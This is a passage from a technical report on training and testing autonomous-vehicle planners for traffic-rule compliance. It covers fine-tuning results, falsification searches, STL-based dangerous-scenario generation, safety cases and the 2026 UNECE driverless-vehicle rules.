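Zeng and colleagues give a good example of changing one rule at a time. They fine-tuned Diffusion Planner on a mix of its original training data and generated scenarios, which made up a ninth of the samples. Each scenario contains a dangerous manoeuvre by another vehicle and a safe response for the planner to copy. In one version, they added a clause requiring the response to keep a 1.5-second gap to the other vehicle, starting 0.2 seconds after the danger became visible.

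The table gives averages over three training runs. A failure is a collision that was the planner's fault or a departure from the drivable area. Progress is the distance the planner travelled as a share of the human driver's distance, measured in the scenes without the dangerous manoeuvre.

| Added training data | Failures in 616 critical scenarios | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
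| Original scenes without the danger | 40.5% | +0.013 |
| Generated scenarios | 34.0% | −0.011 |
| Generated scenarios with the 1.5 s clause | 26.7% | −0.037 |

The last two rows use almost the same dangerous manoeuvres, and only the responses differ. The clause lowered the failure rate by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 10.1). When Zeng and colleagues raised the gap from 1 to 1.5 s in a competing generator, failures fell by 6.5 points. This is strong evidence that the longer gap caused the improvement, although the longer gap also made the planner slower.

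The comparison with the first row is weaker. Zeng and colleagues chose many of the critical scenarios because the planner in that row had failed or come close to the other vehicle in them, which biases the test against that planner. The experiment measured crashes and road departures, so it does not show how often the trained planner kept the 1.5-second gap.

Removing one rule at a time can miss the effect of rules that overlap, such as two rules that both make the car slow down near pedestrians. Comparison with a planner trained without any rules would reveal such an overlap, but Dagda and colleagues' study did not include one.

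### Searching for violations

Ordinary test drives may never include the situations in which a planner fails. Falsification is a deliberate search for them. The engineer chooses what can vary, such as the starting gap and how hard the car in front brakes, and runs the planner in simulation. A search algorithm then changes these values to lower the robustness. If the robustness drops below zero, the engineer has a violation to examine, which disproves the claim that the planner always obeys the rule, at least in the simulator.

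The claim may be false even if the search finds no failures. Suppose the gap ranges from 10 to 100 m and the braking from 0 to 8 m/s², and the planner fails only in a region 0.5 m wide and 0.1 m/s² high. Ten thousand random simulations would miss this region about half the time. The robustness score helps the search if it falls gradually towards the failure, but not if the planner keeps a comfortable margin until its behaviour suddenly changes.

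Zeng and colleagues use STL to generate dangerous scenarios, but they don't adapt the scenarios to the planner under test. In each scenario, one vehicle is the attacker. In the braking scenario, for example, the car in front must brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a full second, so that an ego vehicle that didn't react would hit it.

A large language model drafts the formula from a description. A solver then takes an existing traffic scene and searches for the smallest change to the attacker's path that satisfies the formula. Holding that path fixed, it searches for a safe response by the ego vehicle that begins no earlier than 0.6 s after the danger becomes visible. If it finds one, the collision was avoidable.

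The order matters because a solver, like a planner, can satisfy a formula in unintended ways. When Zeng and colleagues let the ego vehicle's safety clauses change the attacker's path too, the solver satisfied them by moving the attacker out of the way. The share of attempts that produced a valid scenario fell from 71% to 1%.

Their smooth robustness also avoids an error described earlier because it combines a log-sum-exp minimum with a softmax-weighted maximum, neither of which can exceed the exact value. When "not" applies only to predicates, a positive smooth score therefore guarantees a positive exact score. A separate program with no shared code checked the finished scenarios and confirmed 203 of the 204 that the formula had accepted in the main comparison.

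Zeng and colleagues then tested two learned planners on 100 generated scenarios from each of two collections, and on the same scenes without the attack. The percentages are failure rates.

| Collection | Planner | Without attack | With attack | Increase in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9 to 21) |
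| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5 to 25) |

These percentages depend on how dangerous the tester makes the scenarios, so they do not estimate how often the planners would fail on the road. Zeng and colleagues made the CommonRoad braking scenarios harder, so that the ego vehicle had to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the other car. Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 14% to 57%, and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%.

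An unsuccessful search proves little, as the generator's own failures show. Zeng and colleagues tried to generate 16 types of crash from US accident statistics and produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of them. They got none in 24 attempts for cars crossing paths at junctions without traffic lights, although this type accounts for 4.4% of crashes. The search failed because the draft formulas often required the attacker to stay on the ego vehicle's road from the start, which a car arriving from a side road cannot do.

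### From test results to a safety case

None of this evidence is enough to approve a vehicle. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Test results on a safe-distance rule might enter one as follows:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
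|---|---|---|
| The formula captures the legal duty | Review by traffic lawyers | A missing exception |
| The system measures the gap correctly | Comparison with reference sensors | Spray, dirt or unusual vehicles |
| The planner rarely breaks the rule | Clean encounters and searches for violations | Test drives unlike those on the road |
| A violation rarely leads to a crash | Tests of emergency braking | A sensor error that affects both planner and brakes |
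| The claims remain true after launch | Monitoring of the vehicles in use | Violations that the monitor misses |

The manufacturer has to explain why these claims are sufficient together. For example, if the chance of breaking the rule is bounded at 0.1% per encounter, a car with 50 encounters an hour could break it once every 20 hours on average. The manufacturer would have to show why that rate is acceptable, perhaps because the violations are slight and the emergency brakes work independently.

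The argument should present rule training as a design measure. Comparing planners trained with and without the rule can show that the measure works, but the compliance claim still requires tests of the finished vehicle.

A safety case also has to define the conditions the vehicle will operate in, including road types, speed limits, weather and other road users. Engineers use this definition to decide which test drives are relevant. Monitoring after launch can then show whether real traffic differs from the tests. If the actual robustness falls below a 95% conformal limit in much more than 5% of drives, the calibration no longer fits real traffic.

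### What regulators and standards require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country decides how to adopt into its own law.

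The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force immediately unless more than a fifth of them object.

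Both texts require automated vehicles to obey traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

The texts do not specify how much evidence is enough. Sidley notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no numerical performance requirements. In a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own limit on rule violations, and it could use temporal-logic results to do so if the approval authority accepts the formulas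 and the simulator.

Officials are still working out how to apply the texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide. The draft was due for further discussion in September, and a first workshop on putting the rules into practice followed on 15 October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

China has proposed a more detailed test of traffic-rule compliance, with 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, that combines simulation, closed tracks and real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). The proposal is not part of the UN Regulation, but a list of tasks and criteria like this one would make it easier to see which rules a planner's tests had left out.

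UL 4600 is an industry document on the safety of autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800 is one on safety and AI in road vehicles. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes both as basic guidance that is hard to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data.

### What a rule-training study should report

At a minimum, readers need the following information to judge a study's claims about compliance:

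- the legal provision, the exact formula and its constants, and any smoothing used in training
- for each rule, the number of trials in which it applied, the number of violations, and the number of separate drives and locations
- an upper bound on the violation rate that accounts for frames or scenarios from the same drive
- how the researchers chose the test situations, and whether they used any of them to adjust the planner
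- results for every training seed, with paired comparisons against a version trained without rules and versions with one rule removed
- progress, comfort and safety measures that were not part of the training score
- whether the planner drove in closed loop, and whether the program that checked the rules also supplied the training score
- the lowest robustness found in a search for violations, with the ranges searched and the number of simulations
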